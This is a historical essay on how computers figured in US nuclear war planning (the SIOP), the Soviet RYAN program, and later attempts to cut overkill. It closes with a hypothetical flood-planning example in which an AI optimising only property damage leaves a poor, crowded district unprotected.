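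Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, attended briefings at Omaha from 3 to 5 November. The briefers stressed how objective their procedure was and how much of it the machines calculated. *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* reported that the plan involved so many successive judgments that the point system and the calculations based on it were "of very secondary importance". The staff worked out two important parts of the plan on the machines and then redid them by judgment, so the plan did not really use the machine results. Censors removed the sentences that would identify the two parts, but one was probably the assignment of weapons to targets, since the memorandum had just described it.

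The two inquiries differ in emphasis. Kistiakowsky also told Eisenhower that the staff was making "extensive use of computers". Both descriptions could be accurate if the machines produced a lot of output that officers set aside. The Navy had a reason to want a low figure because it had opposed SAC's control of the planning, while Kistiakowsky worked for the president and had no such stake. According to Strategic Air Command's history of SIOP-63, General Power replied that the report showed "a lack of complete familiarization" with his staff's procedures, but the Atlantic commander's representative in Omaha essentially agreed with the report.

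Kistiakowsky thought some uses of the computers might be unsound, and he recommended bringing in more competent people to improve the mathematics, such as those at the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group. He thought poor programming mattered little as long as the plan used the whole alert force, because so many weapons would do enormous damage anyway. He worried about later plans for only the part of the force that might survive a Soviet surprise attack. If the staff assigned those weapons badly, the calculated damage would be lower than the force could achieve, and people might take the result as "evidence" that the United States had too few weapons.

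An invented case shows how large this effect can be. Sixty weapons survive, each with a 0.6 chance of destroying its target, and the guidance calls for destroying 25 of 40 equally important targets.

| Rule for assigning weapons | Targets destroyed with 60 weapons, on average | Weapons needed to destroy 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Three to a target, then on to the next | 18.7 | 81 |
| One to every target, then a second to as many as possible | 28.8 | 45 |

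The force seems to be 21 weapons short under the first rule and has 15 to spare under the second. Both programs use the same odds for each weapon and would carry out their instructions perfectly.

### From punched cards to consoles

For SIOP-63, computers grouped the installations and placed the DGZs, and people planned the sorties. Strategic Air Command's history describes how a planner chose one sortie (the flight of a single bomber or missile) and took a DGZ from the priority list. He studied the enemy's defences, sketched a route and applied the factors that reduced the odds of getting through. If the odds were too low, he tried to improve the flight. If that failed, he looked for another sortie to attack the DGZ and, where possible, another DGZ for the sortie.

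The staff used computers again towards the end of the process. They recorded each sortie on machine-readable cards and sent them to the commands, which prepared detailed flight plans. When the flight plans came back in late May 1962, the staff used a computer to resolve conflicts over when each weapon would reach its target. Comparing every weapon with every other one takes *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 checks, or about 5.8 million for the 3,419 weapons in that plan. Most pairs were too far apart to matter, but doubling the number of weapons would roughly quadruple the number of possible conflicts.

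By the late 1970s, computers "performed virtually all of the calculations used in SIOP planning", according to Strategic Air Command's history for 1975 to 1978. The Program Assisted Console Evaluation and Review system (PACER) helped maintain the file of installations. The Strategic Target and Missile Planning System (STAMPS) supported target development, missile planning and much of the analysis of the war plan. The bomber programs moved from the Data Processing Central system to a newer Honeywell computer.

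The staff kept running short of computing capacity. STAMPS had to grow to several times its original size to handle SIOP-5, the plan that took effect in January 1976. An IBM 370/158 had replaced an older machine in 1974, but the target planners still needed time on another large computer. SAC's experts concluded that they needed two bigger machines but had obtained only one by 1978. Queued jobs competed with requests from people at terminals, and staff had to resolve the conflicts. They also lost time moving output from one computer to another.

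"Virtually all of the calculations" is a narrower claim than virtually all of the planning. Officers still had choices to make, and the programs SAC redesigned for SIOP-5B, an October 1977 revision, gave them "interactive planning tools" for doing so.

| Plans | What computers did | Time to prepare | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIOP-62 | Less than 5 percent of SAC's targeting | About 4 months | 302 |
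| SIOP-63 | Target files, DGZs and timing conflicts | About 8 months | 186 |
| Revisions of the mid-1970s | Virtually all calculations | 15 to 18 months | 326 |

These figures come from Burr and from Strategic Air Command (SAC) histories. The last row is only roughly comparable with the others, because its preparation time runs until the plan took effect. The staff numbers are also rough, since many SAC staff worked for both organizations. Still, the figures give no sign that the computers replaced the planners or shortened their work.

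Computers could have enlarged the planners' errors by letting the staff handle more targets, making judgments seem as authoritative as calculations, building the neglect of fire into files and programs, or speeding up the work so much that nobody had time to question it.

### More targets and more options

SIOP-62 had 16 options, while SIOP-63 allowed as many as 4,000 courses of action. The two numbers aren't comparable, going by Burr's description. The 16 options differed in how much warning the forces had, from launching the alert force immediately to taking 28 hours to launch everything. The SIOP-63 figure also counts choices about which targets and countries to attack.

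SIOP-63 did create extra work, since one bomber could have a different target under each of the five attack options and the commands had committed 1,712 aircraft. But Strategic Air Command's history says the staff coped by working longer days, and it doesn't credit the computers. If anything, the computers would have reduced the number of aiming points, because they searched for the smallest number of DGZs.

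More computing later made a more complicated plan possible, and much of the complication came from attempts to restrain the attack. The computers could keep track of smaller attacks as well as a huge one. In 1970 President Nixon asked whether a president should "be left with the single option of ordering the mass destruction of enemy civilians". Strategic Air Command's history for 1973 and 1974 traces SIOP-5, the plan that required such a large increase in computing capacity, back to statements like this one.

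More options did not necessarily mean less destruction. Burr reports that one insider later described the options in SIOP-63 as "five choices for massive retaliation". But in that case too, the staff and its machines were carrying out instructions, which were to provide alternatives to a single massive blow.

The yearly totals of targets and weapons that would show whether the plan grew as computing capacity grew are still classified. According to Strategic Air Command, the earlier changes to SIOP-4 came mainly from new kinds and numbers of American weapons and from growth in the enemy's target system. That fits the earlier evidence that the stockpile drove the size of the plan. Computers may have removed a practical limit on that size, but no released document shows planners adding targets because a new machine could handle them.

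### Judgment presented as calculation

There is better evidence that the Air Force used computers to make its planning look authoritative. Burr notes that SAC's computers had apparently helped to persuade Thomas Gates. Three months later, the briefers tried to impress Kistiakowsky with them. In September 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that the plan provided for the "optimum employment" of American nuclear forces. "Optimum" would normally mean that somebody had compared the alternatives and found the best one, but Kistiakowsky had found the logic of the weapon assignments "not wholly clear".

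In 1977 the historian of Strategic Air Command (SAC) still cited SAC's "computer abilities, already highly developed at that time" as one reason for the choice of Omaha. The Navy made its estimate of less than 5 percent two months after that choice.

The planning factors show how a judgment could come to look like a measurement. For SIOP-63, a committee averaged several estimates of how often missile warheads would fail to explode, ranging from under 1 percent to 3.3 percent, and proposed 2.7 percent, which Power accepted. For bombs the committee proposed 2 percent, but Power chose 5 because he thought the crew might make mistakes. According to Strategic Air Command's history, the allowance for weather and darkness was a plain average of the odds for a flight in good conditions and one in prohibitive conditions, and Power admitted that nobody could prove such judgments right or wrong. All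 of these numbers were multiplied together, so someone reading only the final damage expectancy could not tell which came from data and which from a general's opinion.

However, the people best placed to object were not misled. Kistiakowsky saw the weakness of the machine calculations within three days, and Blackburn's inquiry had already reported on it. When Robert McNamara visited Omaha in February 1961, he questioned the damage criteria and the odds. The computers' prestige seems to have helped SAC win control of the planning more than it protected the plan from later criticism. None of the papers discussed here shows an official dropping an objection because a computer had produced the number. But officials who trusted the figures would have had little reason to record it, so the effect may have been larger than the papers suggest.

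### Programs with no place for fire

Once an organization has coded thousands of installations by their resistance to blast and written programs around those codes, accounting for fire damage means recoding the installations and rewriting the programs. That could make a bad method expensive to abandon. Some officials who put off a decision on the Brode–Small fire model asked whether the difference it would make justified the time and cost, which may have included the cost of new software.

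No released document shows that the planners left fire out because their programs were hard to rewrite, and the timing counts against that explanation. Burr reports that the questions Blackburn's office prepared in October 1960 included some about data processing and some about the cumulative effects of an attack, such as fires that would burn more fiercely because bombs had destroyed the pumping stations that supplied water. The Navy was therefore asking about fire when computers did very little of the targeting, and the planners left it out even though they had few programs to rewrite.

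The JSTPS also had chances to add fire prediction to its software later. Strategic Air Command reported that it had 12 to 15 people work full time, starting 18 months ahead, to redesign the bomber programs "from top to bottom" for SIOP-5B. The staff also replaced several of its main computers in the same decade. These upgrades would not have solved the problem of predicting fire, but they show that the JSTPS could get major software changes when it thought they mattered. When Vice Admiral Colley cancelled the fire research, he didn't blame the programs.

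In January 1976 the JSTPS and SAC appointed a team of analysts to document the whole planning process and to model its manual and automated procedures. They probably would not have needed the team if a good description had already existed, which is one sign that the planning system had become hard to understand. An assumption can survive in such a system because nobody remembers it is there. But senior officials had complained in writing about the neglect of fire since 1960, so it had not been forgotten. The planners were committed to a method, and there is much better evidence for that commitment than for the claim that software held them to it.

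### Speed

Strategic Air Command reports that the planning cycle stayed at 15 to 18 months, although SIOP-5 was much harder to plan than SIOP-4. The added computing capacity therefore went into a more complicated plan rather than faster planning. This is evidence against the idea that computers enlarged the error by speeding up the work.

The planners had to ration computer time. Each step had to be nearly complete before the next could begin, and the staff had to reserve time for checking calculations as well as making them. In 1974 the staff extended an existing revision of SIOP-4 for six months instead of producing a new one. Strategic Air Command's historian compared the extension to a patch on an inner tube. It freed working hours and computer time for SIOP-5.

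The computers did save time on particular jobs. When late changes in the forces required the staff to recalculate the damage expectancy for SIOP-5, they found enough extra computer capacity to finish on schedule. Without it, the planners might have had to miss the date or leave old numbers in the plan. But this does not show that computers led officials to rush past their doubts. The review that was rushed took place in late 1960, when the Chiefs had a few weeks to look at SIOP-62 because of a deadline that people had set.

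### Would the plan have been excessive without computers?

In June 1956, Strategic Air Command (SAC) was already asking for 3,400 aiming points. The contents page of its study lists damage criteria, accuracy, operational factors and reserves, so the main elements of the later calculations were in place four years before the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff existed. The Air Force's big investment in computerized command systems came later. Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, dates the start of nearly two dozen such systems to the late 1950s. Most descended from SAGE, an air defence network in which computers processed radar data for human operators. These systems were for command rather than targeting, so they are only indirect evidence of what tools SAC's planners had in 1956.

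Kistiakowsky also traced the staff's criteria for selecting targets and assessing damage to study 2009, which had followed two earlier SAC war plans, ALPHA and BRAVO. In these respects he considered SIOP-62 a refinement and expansion of what SAC already had. Study 2009 was supposed to be the president's independent check on how much destruction was enough. If it borrowed its criteria from SAC, SAC later received its own assumptions back as guidance approved by the president.

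Without computers in 1960, the officers in Omaha would have had to do by hand the 5 percent of the work that the machines did, and they were already redoing some of the machine results. The guidance, the blast tables and the stockpile would have been the same, and the planners would still have looked for a target for every available weapon. The plan might have had more badly placed DGZs or more timing conflicts, but it probably would not have had many fewer weapons.

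The same experiment is harder to run on the plans of the 1970s. A staff of 326 could not have done all those calculations by hand, so it would have needed a simpler plan, though not necessarily a smaller one. SIOP-62, which the staff produced in four months with little help from machines, was simple because it sent nearly everything at once. Planners without computers might well have gone back to something similar.

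Computing probably sustained overkill by keeping a very large plan workable and up to date, though the documents do not quite prove even that. It did not create overkill. People chose the 95 percent damage goal that appears in the review published by the National Security Archive, and either a faster machine or a larger staff could help planners meet it.

The critics used models too. The Navy ran its own simulation of SIOP-62 in 1961. Later that year the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Atlantic and Pacific commands proposed that the staff use a computer to combine the effects of weather, enemy defences and prelaunch losses when assessing the plan. According to Strategic Air Command, the four thought this would show those effects more accurately. Power decided against the proposal.

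The JSTPS had planned two war games of its own for SIOP-62, one between opposing teams of officers and one on a computer. Power stopped the game between officers after the Navy's simulation raised fears about secrecy, and he had its records destroyed. The computer evaluation went ahead in a much reduced form. This was the study that identified enemy action as the largest cause of losses before launch. It considered one force with a third of its strength on alert and another with half.

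So a computer helped expose a real omission in SIOP-62, but correcting it was a reason to assign more weapons to a target. The study did not examine whether the required damage was too high. The war games of the 1970s had a similar limit. They tested whether each plan could achieve the objectives in the guidance, and according to Strategic Air Command, the results tended to show that it could. Such a test can reveal that a plan does too little, but not that it does far too much.

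### The Soviet program RYAN

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, used a computer to look for signs of the kind of attack being planned in Omaha. In 1981 the Soviet Union deployed the program, called RYAN from the Russian words for a sudden nuclear missile attack. Blank writes that it modelled 40,000 military, political and economic factors, including 292 indicators that agents reported from abroad. More than 200 people entered the data.

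RYAN expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet leaders had decided that the balance was stable at 70 percent or above, and by 1983 the figure had fallen to 45. Agents also watched for activity around government offices in Washington, including in the White House parking lot, and checked how much blood was in blood banks. Some indicators were based on the assumption that the West would prepare for war in the same way as the Soviet Union and its allies.

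In November 1983 NATO practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Parts of the Soviet air force went on alert and prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The exercise ended without a clash. The American government took years to learn how seriously Moscow had taken it. By Blank's account, a presidential intelligence board looked at the episode again after a defector provided information and an American general in charge of Air Force intelligence in Europe wrote a letter.

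Blank mostly blames the software, but his closing lessons include the milder claim that RYAN amplified paranoia Soviet leaders already had. His evidence better supports that claim. The Soviets built the software because they already feared a first strike, and in 1983 they had other reasons to be afraid. The United States was deploying missiles in Europe that could reach Moscow in less than eight minutes, and President Reagan had announced a programme to shoot down Soviet missiles.

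People had also distorted the information before it reached the computer. Most KGB station chiefs and case officers thought Moscow was being paranoid, but they reported what they believed their leaders wanted to hear. These reports would have been just as misleading on paper. The program may have given them more authority by turning them into one number with a danger line at 70 percent. SAC's briefers claimed the same kind of authority for their calculations, but RYAN may be the better example of it, since Kistiakowsky could question SAC's staff and report straight to the president, while the KGB's doubters apparently kept quiet.

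The figures and the causal claim both come from Blank's retrospective essay, so they deserve some caution. The essay does not separate the effect of RYAN's score from the effects of the agents' reports and the new missiles. Showing that the computer itself mattered would require evidence that Soviet leaders treated the fall to 45 percent as a reason to act, and the essay gives no example of a decision that depended on it.

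## Who tried to correct the plan and what changed

Unlike the KGB's doubters, American officers and advisers put their objections to the war plan in writing, several of them before it took effect. Over the next thirty years, rival services, White House aides, defense secretaries and presidents tried to change it. Their success depended mostly on what information they could see and what changes they could order.

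### The first objections

According to Burr, Eisenhower said the first report he received on SIOP-62 "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". He had the authority to send the plan back, but he was about to leave office, and he let it go ahead.

Army and Navy leaders thought that the plan would put too many weapons on Soviet and Chinese territory and that the fallout would endanger Americans. The commandant of the Marine Corps objected that it attacked every communist country on a single list, whether or not that country was at war with the United States. In a war over Berlin, American bombers might have destroyed Chinese cities even if China had stayed out. The guidance had not required a way to spare China, though the staff later added a limited option to do so.

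In early 1961 the Joint Chiefs asked the services and commands for comments. Strategic Air Command's history of SIOP-63 records that the Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commands all complained about the level of damage and civilian deaths. They wanted planners to count radiation and fire as well as blast, so that fewer weapons would be needed. In June the Atlantic commander's representative in Omaha also asked planners to aim to neutralize enemy forces instead of destroying them completely, and to keep a reserve until they knew what the first attack had achieved. His Pacific colleague called for "a searching analysis of methodology and philosophy".

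General Power told the Joint Chiefs in February that the existing guidance was good enough for the next plan. He repeated this in June, and in July he said planning could proceed under the old instructions if no new ones arrived by 1 August. He had some reason to hurry, since the whole staff agreed that four months had been too short for the first plan. He also accepted that individual planning factors needed review. But his timetable would have settled the dispute over the guidance in favour of the old instructions. The Chiefs told him to wait, and the new guidance came on 30 October.

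The critics had officers on the staff who understood the calculations, but when those officers disagreed with SAC's, Power made the decision. *History of the United States Strategic Command* (Clark, Giroux and White, 2004) describes how the Army and Navy had accused the Air Force of "bootstrapping", or finding more targets to justify more bombers. The charge was plausible, but because the services were competing for the same money, an Air Force officer could easily dismiss it as envy.

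Fallout was a better test of the staff's obedience, because the Joint Chiefs had set limits on the radiation dose in friendly and neutral countries. The history of SIOP-63 claims that the first plan met these limits by exploding many weapons in the air instead of at the surface. The earlier history of SIOP-62 concedes that the plan would have exceeded them. Critics pointed out that the calculation used average seasonal winds and left out American weapons that were not part of the SIOP. It also left out Soviet weapons.

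For SIOP-63 the Chiefs asked for a stricter calculation that added up the fallout from successive weapons. The planners reduced yields, raised the height of explosions and changed which aircraft or missile attacked which target. In May 1962 the doses still exceeded the limits at some of the points they monitored. The Chiefs asked the planners to keep trying and had the Joint Staff examine whether the limits were right. In June the Chiefs approved the plan without revision, even though they had given the planners a clear instruction to restrain the attack and the plan did not meet it.

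### The war games of 1961

Power had agreed that SIOP-62 needed testing. On 5 December 1960, three days after its approval, he ordered the staff's two war games. He wanted to measure the plan's effectiveness, find improvements for later plans and train the planners. But he gave the work to the general whose division had matched the weapons with the targets, so the planners would have been testing their own plan.

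In August 1961 Power received the results of the Navy's simulation. He thought its assumptions were unrealistic and its conclusions therefore invalid. He was more alarmed that civilian organizations had taken part and might have learned about the strengths and weaknesses of American forces, their tactics and their devices for getting past Soviet defences. The Navy was confident that no secrets had leaked. Power asked the Joint Chiefs to make other commands stop any game that involved SAC's forces, besides stopping the game between the staff's own officers and having its records destroyed.

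The concern about secrecy was legitimate, since a leak of the plan's weak points would have helped Soviet air defences. But it poorly explains the destruction of the staff's own work, which officers with the right clearances had done in Omaha. The staff history gives no other reason. It also does not report what the Navy found, so it is unclear whether the simulation showed that a smaller attack would have been enough.

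The Chiefs gave Power part of what he wanted. In November they barred civilian contractors from games of current war plans and reserved games of the most important joint plans for Power and the heads of the major commands. They refused to stop commanders from evaluating the parts of a plan that directly concerned them, but commanders could no longer get help from contractors, who had less stake in any service's budget. The next April the Chiefs ordered a comprehensive game of SIOP-63, to be run by Power's staff.

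### Kaysen's small raid

Carl Kaysen was a Harvard economist who had worked for about a month under McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser. On 5 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, he sent the White House memorandum *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* to General Maxwell Taylor, the president's military representative. In it he criticized SIOP-62 and sketched a much smaller attack.

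Kaysen first asked what would happen after a false alarm. SAC's bombers could fly for about six hours before reaching the line where they needed a further order to attack. If the president recalled them there, they would need about eight hours on the ground before launching again. By then the alert force, with nearly half the weapons, would be out of action, and another 22 percent of the full force would have taken off. The Soviets could exploit this with a feint. American leaders might also hesitate to call an alarm false, because the recall would leave them weaker in the middle of a crisis. A damage calculation could not reveal this problem because it covered only what happened after the decision to attack.

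He then questioned the size of the attack. American plans for Berlin began with ground forces trying to reopen access to the city. If the Soviets drove them back, the next step was the SIOP. Kaysen gave these estimates of what it would do to the Soviet Union, counting only deaths in the first 72 hours:

| Force launched | Weapons | Population killed | Urban population killed | Floor space destroyed |
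|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert force | almost 1,500 | 37% | 55% | 75% |
| Full force | about 3,400 | 54% | 71% | 82% |

The full force had more than twice as many weapons as the alert force, but it would have destroyed only 7 percentage points more floor space. It would have killed another 17 percent of the population.

Kaysen's alternative was a surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. He counted 88 aiming points (DGZs): 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases and 16 points at missile sites. The first wave would attack the 62 at home bases and missile sites. A third of these were close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers could cover them all. Kaysen assumed that a quarter of the bombers would fail to arrive, so he raised the number to 55. They would fly low, cross the Soviet border at scattered points and drop their first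 bombs within 15 minutes of each other. Other aircraft would attack the staging bases an hour later. He expected between half a million and a million Soviet deaths from the initial raid if there were no gross errors in the bombing.

Kaysen called his 25 percent allowance "quite arbitrary", and the planners in Omaha would have recognized a difficulty it hides, which is that nobody knows in advance which bombers will fail. If each has a 75 percent chance of arriving and the 14 spares follow routes with two targets, an average of about ten of the 62 DGZs would escape the first wave even if every bomb worked. Sending two bombers on every route would reduce that to about four, but it would take 82 aircraft. Kaysen wanted a small raid because a large one would probably alert the Soviets in time to launch their own weapons. The high assurance the planners demanded would therefore have made surprise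 harder to achieve, and Kaysen had to accept that some Soviet weapons would survive in order to keep the raid small.

He hoped that sparing Soviet cities and keeping most American weapons in reserve would deter the Soviets from using those survivors. It is hard to know whether a government under nuclear attack would have noticed such restraint. Even so, he was only asking for a study. He wanted SAC to examine the effects of a false alarm, and the Chiefs and the planning staff to prepare alternatives for Berlin.

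Taylor forwarded the memorandum to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs the next day and asked for comments. Two days later an officer on the Joint Staff wrote a short profile of Kaysen, noting that his post was "presumably temporary" but that people said he had considerable influence. SIOP-62 stayed in force until 31 July 1962. The guidance for the next plan included a preemptive strike on nuclear forces alone. McNamara's office had been asking for similar choices since the spring, so this does not show that Kaysen influenced the guidance.

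### McNamara's options

In May 1961 (the staff history says 1962, but must mean 1961), the Chiefs passed on proposals from McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, for ways to keep weapons in reserve and to avoid attacking cities, government control centres or particular countries. The commanders replied that they favoured flexibility but could not yet avoid cities, because they had to judge every target by military necessity until American forces could survive a first strike. The Chiefs and Power also listed flexibility that the plan already had, such as exempting a country or recalling bombers after launch.

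This reply was partly sound. A president who wants to attack in stages needs weapons that survive and a way to send orders during a nuclear war. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, the first deputy director of the JSTPS, doubted that communications would last and preferred to rely on commanders to do their best with what they had. SIOP-63 had too few missiles to keep any in a protected reserve.

McNamara had far more authority than Kaysen, and SIOP-63 gave the president five options and a way to exclude China from the attack. But the planners built the smaller options from parts of the largest one and applied the same high damage requirements to them. The Chiefs gave the lowest priority for weapons to the option of retaliating against nuclear forces alone, and their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, doubted that anyone would ever use it. McNamara praised Power's staff for the resulting plan. Burr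 concludes that the Chiefs accepted the new choices but were reluctant to change the plan's fundamental character.

Even the plan's option to spare China depended on commanders being able to reach the president. In 1964 President Johnson approved secret instructions for commanders who could not reach him after a Soviet nuclear attack. According to the National Security Archive, the instructions authorized retaliation against the entire "Sino-Soviet" bloc, and Johnson did not remove that requirement until 1968.

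McNamara was also confident that in a real war he and the president could improvise an attack without using the SIOP's options. That confidence would have given him less reason to fight the Chiefs over what the options contained. It was odd to rely on improvising, given what Parker had said about communications.

### Assured destruction

McNamara had more success limiting how many weapons the services bought. The standard of "assured destruction" gave him a limit. Once U.S. forces could absorb a Soviet attack and still kill, for example, 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry, a service needed another argument for buying more. The staff's damage requirements had no such limit, because each new Soviet base justified more weapons.

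By Kaysen's figures, the alert force of 1961 already met that standard, since it would have killed 37 percent of the Soviet population and destroyed 75 percent of floor space. The comparison is rough, because floor space is only a proxy for industry and the alert force might have lost some weapons before launch. Still, it suggests that officials buying weapons could consider an arsenal more than sufficient while the officers assigning those weapons to targets considered it barely enough.

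The calculation restrained budget arguments but did not govern the SIOP. When McNamara's office decided that a force was large enough, the planners still found a target for every weapon in it. A ceiling on missiles also does little to limit warheads once each missile carries several. The new measure also led the Joint Staff to suggest, in the 1964 review, that planners might judge an attack on an enemy society mainly by how many people it killed and treat industrial damage as secondary. The National Security Archive could not establish whether planners adopted the idea.

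McNamara's analysts tried once more to have the planning itself reviewed. Kent's memoir, published by RAND, dates this to the mid- to late 1960s. The three analysts who objected to the 200 warheads for Tallinn had listed about ten faults in the planning factors and recommended a group to review them all. McNamara told Air Force leaders he had little choice but to form it. The Air Force's chief of staff suspected the analysts really wanted to move the planning to the secretary's office, and persuaded McNamara to let Kent examine their report first.

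Kent answered only the point about Tallinn, leaving the other nine criticisms unanswered, and the proposal for a review went no further. He later concluded that anyone who wants to discredit a report should concentrate on its most obvious error. That was good bureaucratic tactics, but it did not address the rest of the criticism. Kent's account of the plan was also unreliable in places. He wrote that planners assigned more than one weapon to a DGZ only "in rare instances", but the average in 1961 was three.

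### Nixon, Kissinger and Carter

A week after taking office in January 1969, Richard Nixon heard his first briefing on the SIOP. He and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, thought its attack options too large to be believable as threats or usable in a crisis. A collection of documents from the National Security Archive (2005) gives the size of each option in 1971:

| Attack | Weapons | Installations |
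|---|---|---|
| Preemptive, nuclear forces and high-level control centres | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Preemptive, the above and other military targets | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Preemptive, all targets including cities | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory, all targets including cities | 4,000 | 6,400 |
| Retaliatory, nuclear and other military targets | 3,200 | 2,100 |

The smallest attacks used three quarters as many weapons as the largest, and almost as many as all of SIOP-62. Including the cities added 4,300 installations but took only 700 more weapons, partly because many of those installations were close together. A president who spared cities would therefore have withheld only a small part of the force.

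The Archive's page on the 1964 review gives a much lower figure for the first of these attacks, about 1,750 weapons in 1969. The number of weapons may have nearly doubled in two years as missiles with several warheads entered service. But 1,750 is also very close to the number of installations, so one of the sources may have confused weapons with installations.

Kissinger, Nixon's adviser, spent years asking for options for smaller attacks. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs reported that the SIOP was fine as it was and that changing it would weaken it. Kissinger flew to Omaha in March 1970 to learn about the plan, and SAC's commander later reported that the briefers had deliberately not gone into "certain aspects of the SIOP". In July Kissinger urged Nixon to order a study of what he called the "horror strategy", but Nixon showed little enthusiasm.

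The work moved faster once the Pentagon took it up. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, ordered a detailed analysis of the SIOP in August 1970. A White House committee used the results and found that American forces could not destroy a significant part of Soviet nuclear forces, so they could do little to limit damage to the United States. Limiting that damage was the main military reason for attacking Soviet nuclear forces first. In 1972 Laird had John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, lead a panel on more flexible plans. Nixon signed a directive based on the panel's ideas in January 1974, and SIOP-5 took effect two years later, seven years after Nixon's first briefing.

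Foster's panel added limited and selective attacks to the plan but kept the existing options as "major attacks". In April 1974, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger signed guidance that still called for moderate damage to about 70 percent of the enemy's war-supporting economy. It allowed damage expectancies of 90 percent, and higher for some attacks. Planners still based their damage calculations on blast.

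Some officials doubted that small attacks were an improvement. Members of the State Department's planning staff warned in December 1973 that such attacks could weaken deterrence and make leaders too confident about using nuclear weapons. General John Meyer, SAC's commander, doubted that the Soviets would regard an attack of more than a few missiles as limited. Kissinger was trying to correct the plan's lack of choice, which was the wrong priority for a critic who mainly feared that someone would use the weapons.

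By the end of the decade President Carter's administration had issued guidance that gave less weight to preventing Soviet economic recovery, a goal planners had found very complicated. According to Burr, the structure of the options first changed fundamentally in the late 1970s. He adds that even the more flexible and precise attacks that followed would have caused enormous destruction.

### The review of 1989 to 1991

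The next review examined the targets themselves. The best contemporary account is the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc*, from spring 1991. A small team of senior Pentagon civilians had just finished the two-year study, with the Joint Chiefs' endorsement, and the report went to Defense Secretary Dick Cheney for approval. The newspaper does not name the team's members, but later accounts associate the review with Franklin Miller, a civilian official who worked on nuclear policy.

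The reviewers found targets that were hard to justify, such as unmanned backup command posts and reserve airstrips. Planners were aiming four or more weapons at some underground command centres and setting damage expectancies higher than necessary. One former senior official complained that the planners seemed to have targeted "almost every telephone pole".

General Lee Butler had pushed for the review as the Joint Chiefs' head of strategic plans. In January 1991 he took over SAC, and with it the JSTPS. He told Congress that he would go through every target and every weapon assigned to it, which he called "my sanity check". *Nuclear Targeting Strategy*, a blog post by capitalistimperialistpig (2017) that appears to reproduce a passage from a book, adds that he found remote bridges, railways and roads with several warheads assigned to each. The post is weak evidence by itself, but it fits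 the newspaper's report.

Two unnamed sources told the newspaper that the review would remove well over 1,000 targets, and perhaps more than 2,000, from a list of about 8,500. The old plan had assigned about 12,000 weapons to that list. Planners had already made some of the cuts, and others were due in the plan that took effect that October.

About 1,000 of the deleted targets were in Eastern Europe, where communist governments had fallen and Soviet troops were leaving. Those changes would eventually have forced any competent staff to make the same cuts. The reviewers chose the remaining cuts on their own judgment, and these could be anything from a small number to more than 1,000 targets inside the Soviet Union. On these figures, they removed at most about an eighth of the list on their own judgment.

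The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which the two countries signed that July, also explains some of the cuts. Officials expected it to reduce the American arsenal to about 9,000 weapons during the decade. The old plan had 1.4 weapons for each target. With 9,000 weapons, the ratio would still be 1.4 if the plan had 2,000 fewer targets, and 1.2 if it had 1,000 fewer. The target list was shrinking at about the same rate as the stockpile, much as the two had once grown together. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Dr. Strangelove Takes a Break* called the cut in targets "inherent" in the planned reductions.

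But a smaller arsenal does not explain why anyone noticed that a command post was unmanned, or questioned the rule that put four weapons on a bunker. The Soviet Union's collapse cannot explain the review either, because the review ended nine months earlier. Planners had made two smaller cuts to the target list before, then found new targets when more weapons arrived. In 1991 few new weapons were coming, so the cuts had a better chance of lasting.

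The reviewers also had advantages that earlier critics lacked. They could see individual targets, Cheney was willing to spend time on the details, and senior officers had asked for the study. Butler could then order changes in Omaha himself. Kaysen, who had some of the relevant information, had no authority over the planners. McNamara did have that authority, but he never got a full review of their assumptions.

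An older obstacle, according to Clark and his colleagues, was that the JSTPS stayed out of decisions about how many weapons to buy. This separation became "a matter of organizational dogma". General Russell Dougherty, who directed the staff in the 1970s, praised it for resisting attempts to draw it into those decisions. The separation protected the planners from some political pressure, but it also meant that their job did not include asking whether fewer weapons would be enough. The United States Strategic Command replaced SAC and took over nuclear planning in June 1992.

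By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Cheney had ordered a very small group of senior officials to re-examine the war plans. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that experts inside and outside the government were surprised that President Bush had not ordered a wider review.

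## Whether the precedent carries over to AI

An institution that plans with AI might notice its mistakes sooner than the SIOP's planners did, because its software can answer questions and raise doubts. But the institution might also pursue a bad objective more thoroughly than those planners could.

The argument by analogy starts with an institution that sets an objective and decides which categories to measure. An intent-aligned AI, one that tries to do what its operators want, pursues that objective competently. In every case the institution handles, it moves effort to wherever the measured return is highest and away from anything the categories omit. Planners who work by rough custom sometimes protect the omitted things by accident, and this protection is lost when a better planner replaces them.

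### A flood-planning office

A hypothetical flood-planning office counts only property damage. It can afford six sections of flood wall for three districts, each of which has room for four sections. The Harbour is rich and thinly populated, Millside is poor and crowded, and the Old Town is in between. The table shows how much property damage each additional section would prevent, in millions of dollars a year, and how many residents it would protect.

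| District | First section | Second | Third | Fourth | Residents protected per section |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 100 |
| Old Town | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 300 |
| Millside | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1,000 |

For years the office has given each district two sections, mostly to avoid arguments. Then it asks an AI to prevent as much damage as possible.

| Plan | Harbour | Old Town | Millside | Damage prevented ($ million a year) | Residents protected |
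|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old custom | 2 | 2 | 2 | 35 | 2,800 |
| AI, counting property only | 4 | 2 | 0 | 40 | 1,000 |
| AI, also counting $10,000 a year per resident | 1 | 1 | 4 | 24.5 | 4,400 |

The AI's first plan prevents 14 percent more damage for the same money, so the return on each section also rises. Those are the numbers the office reports. But the plan protects almost two thirds fewer residents and gives Millside no wall.

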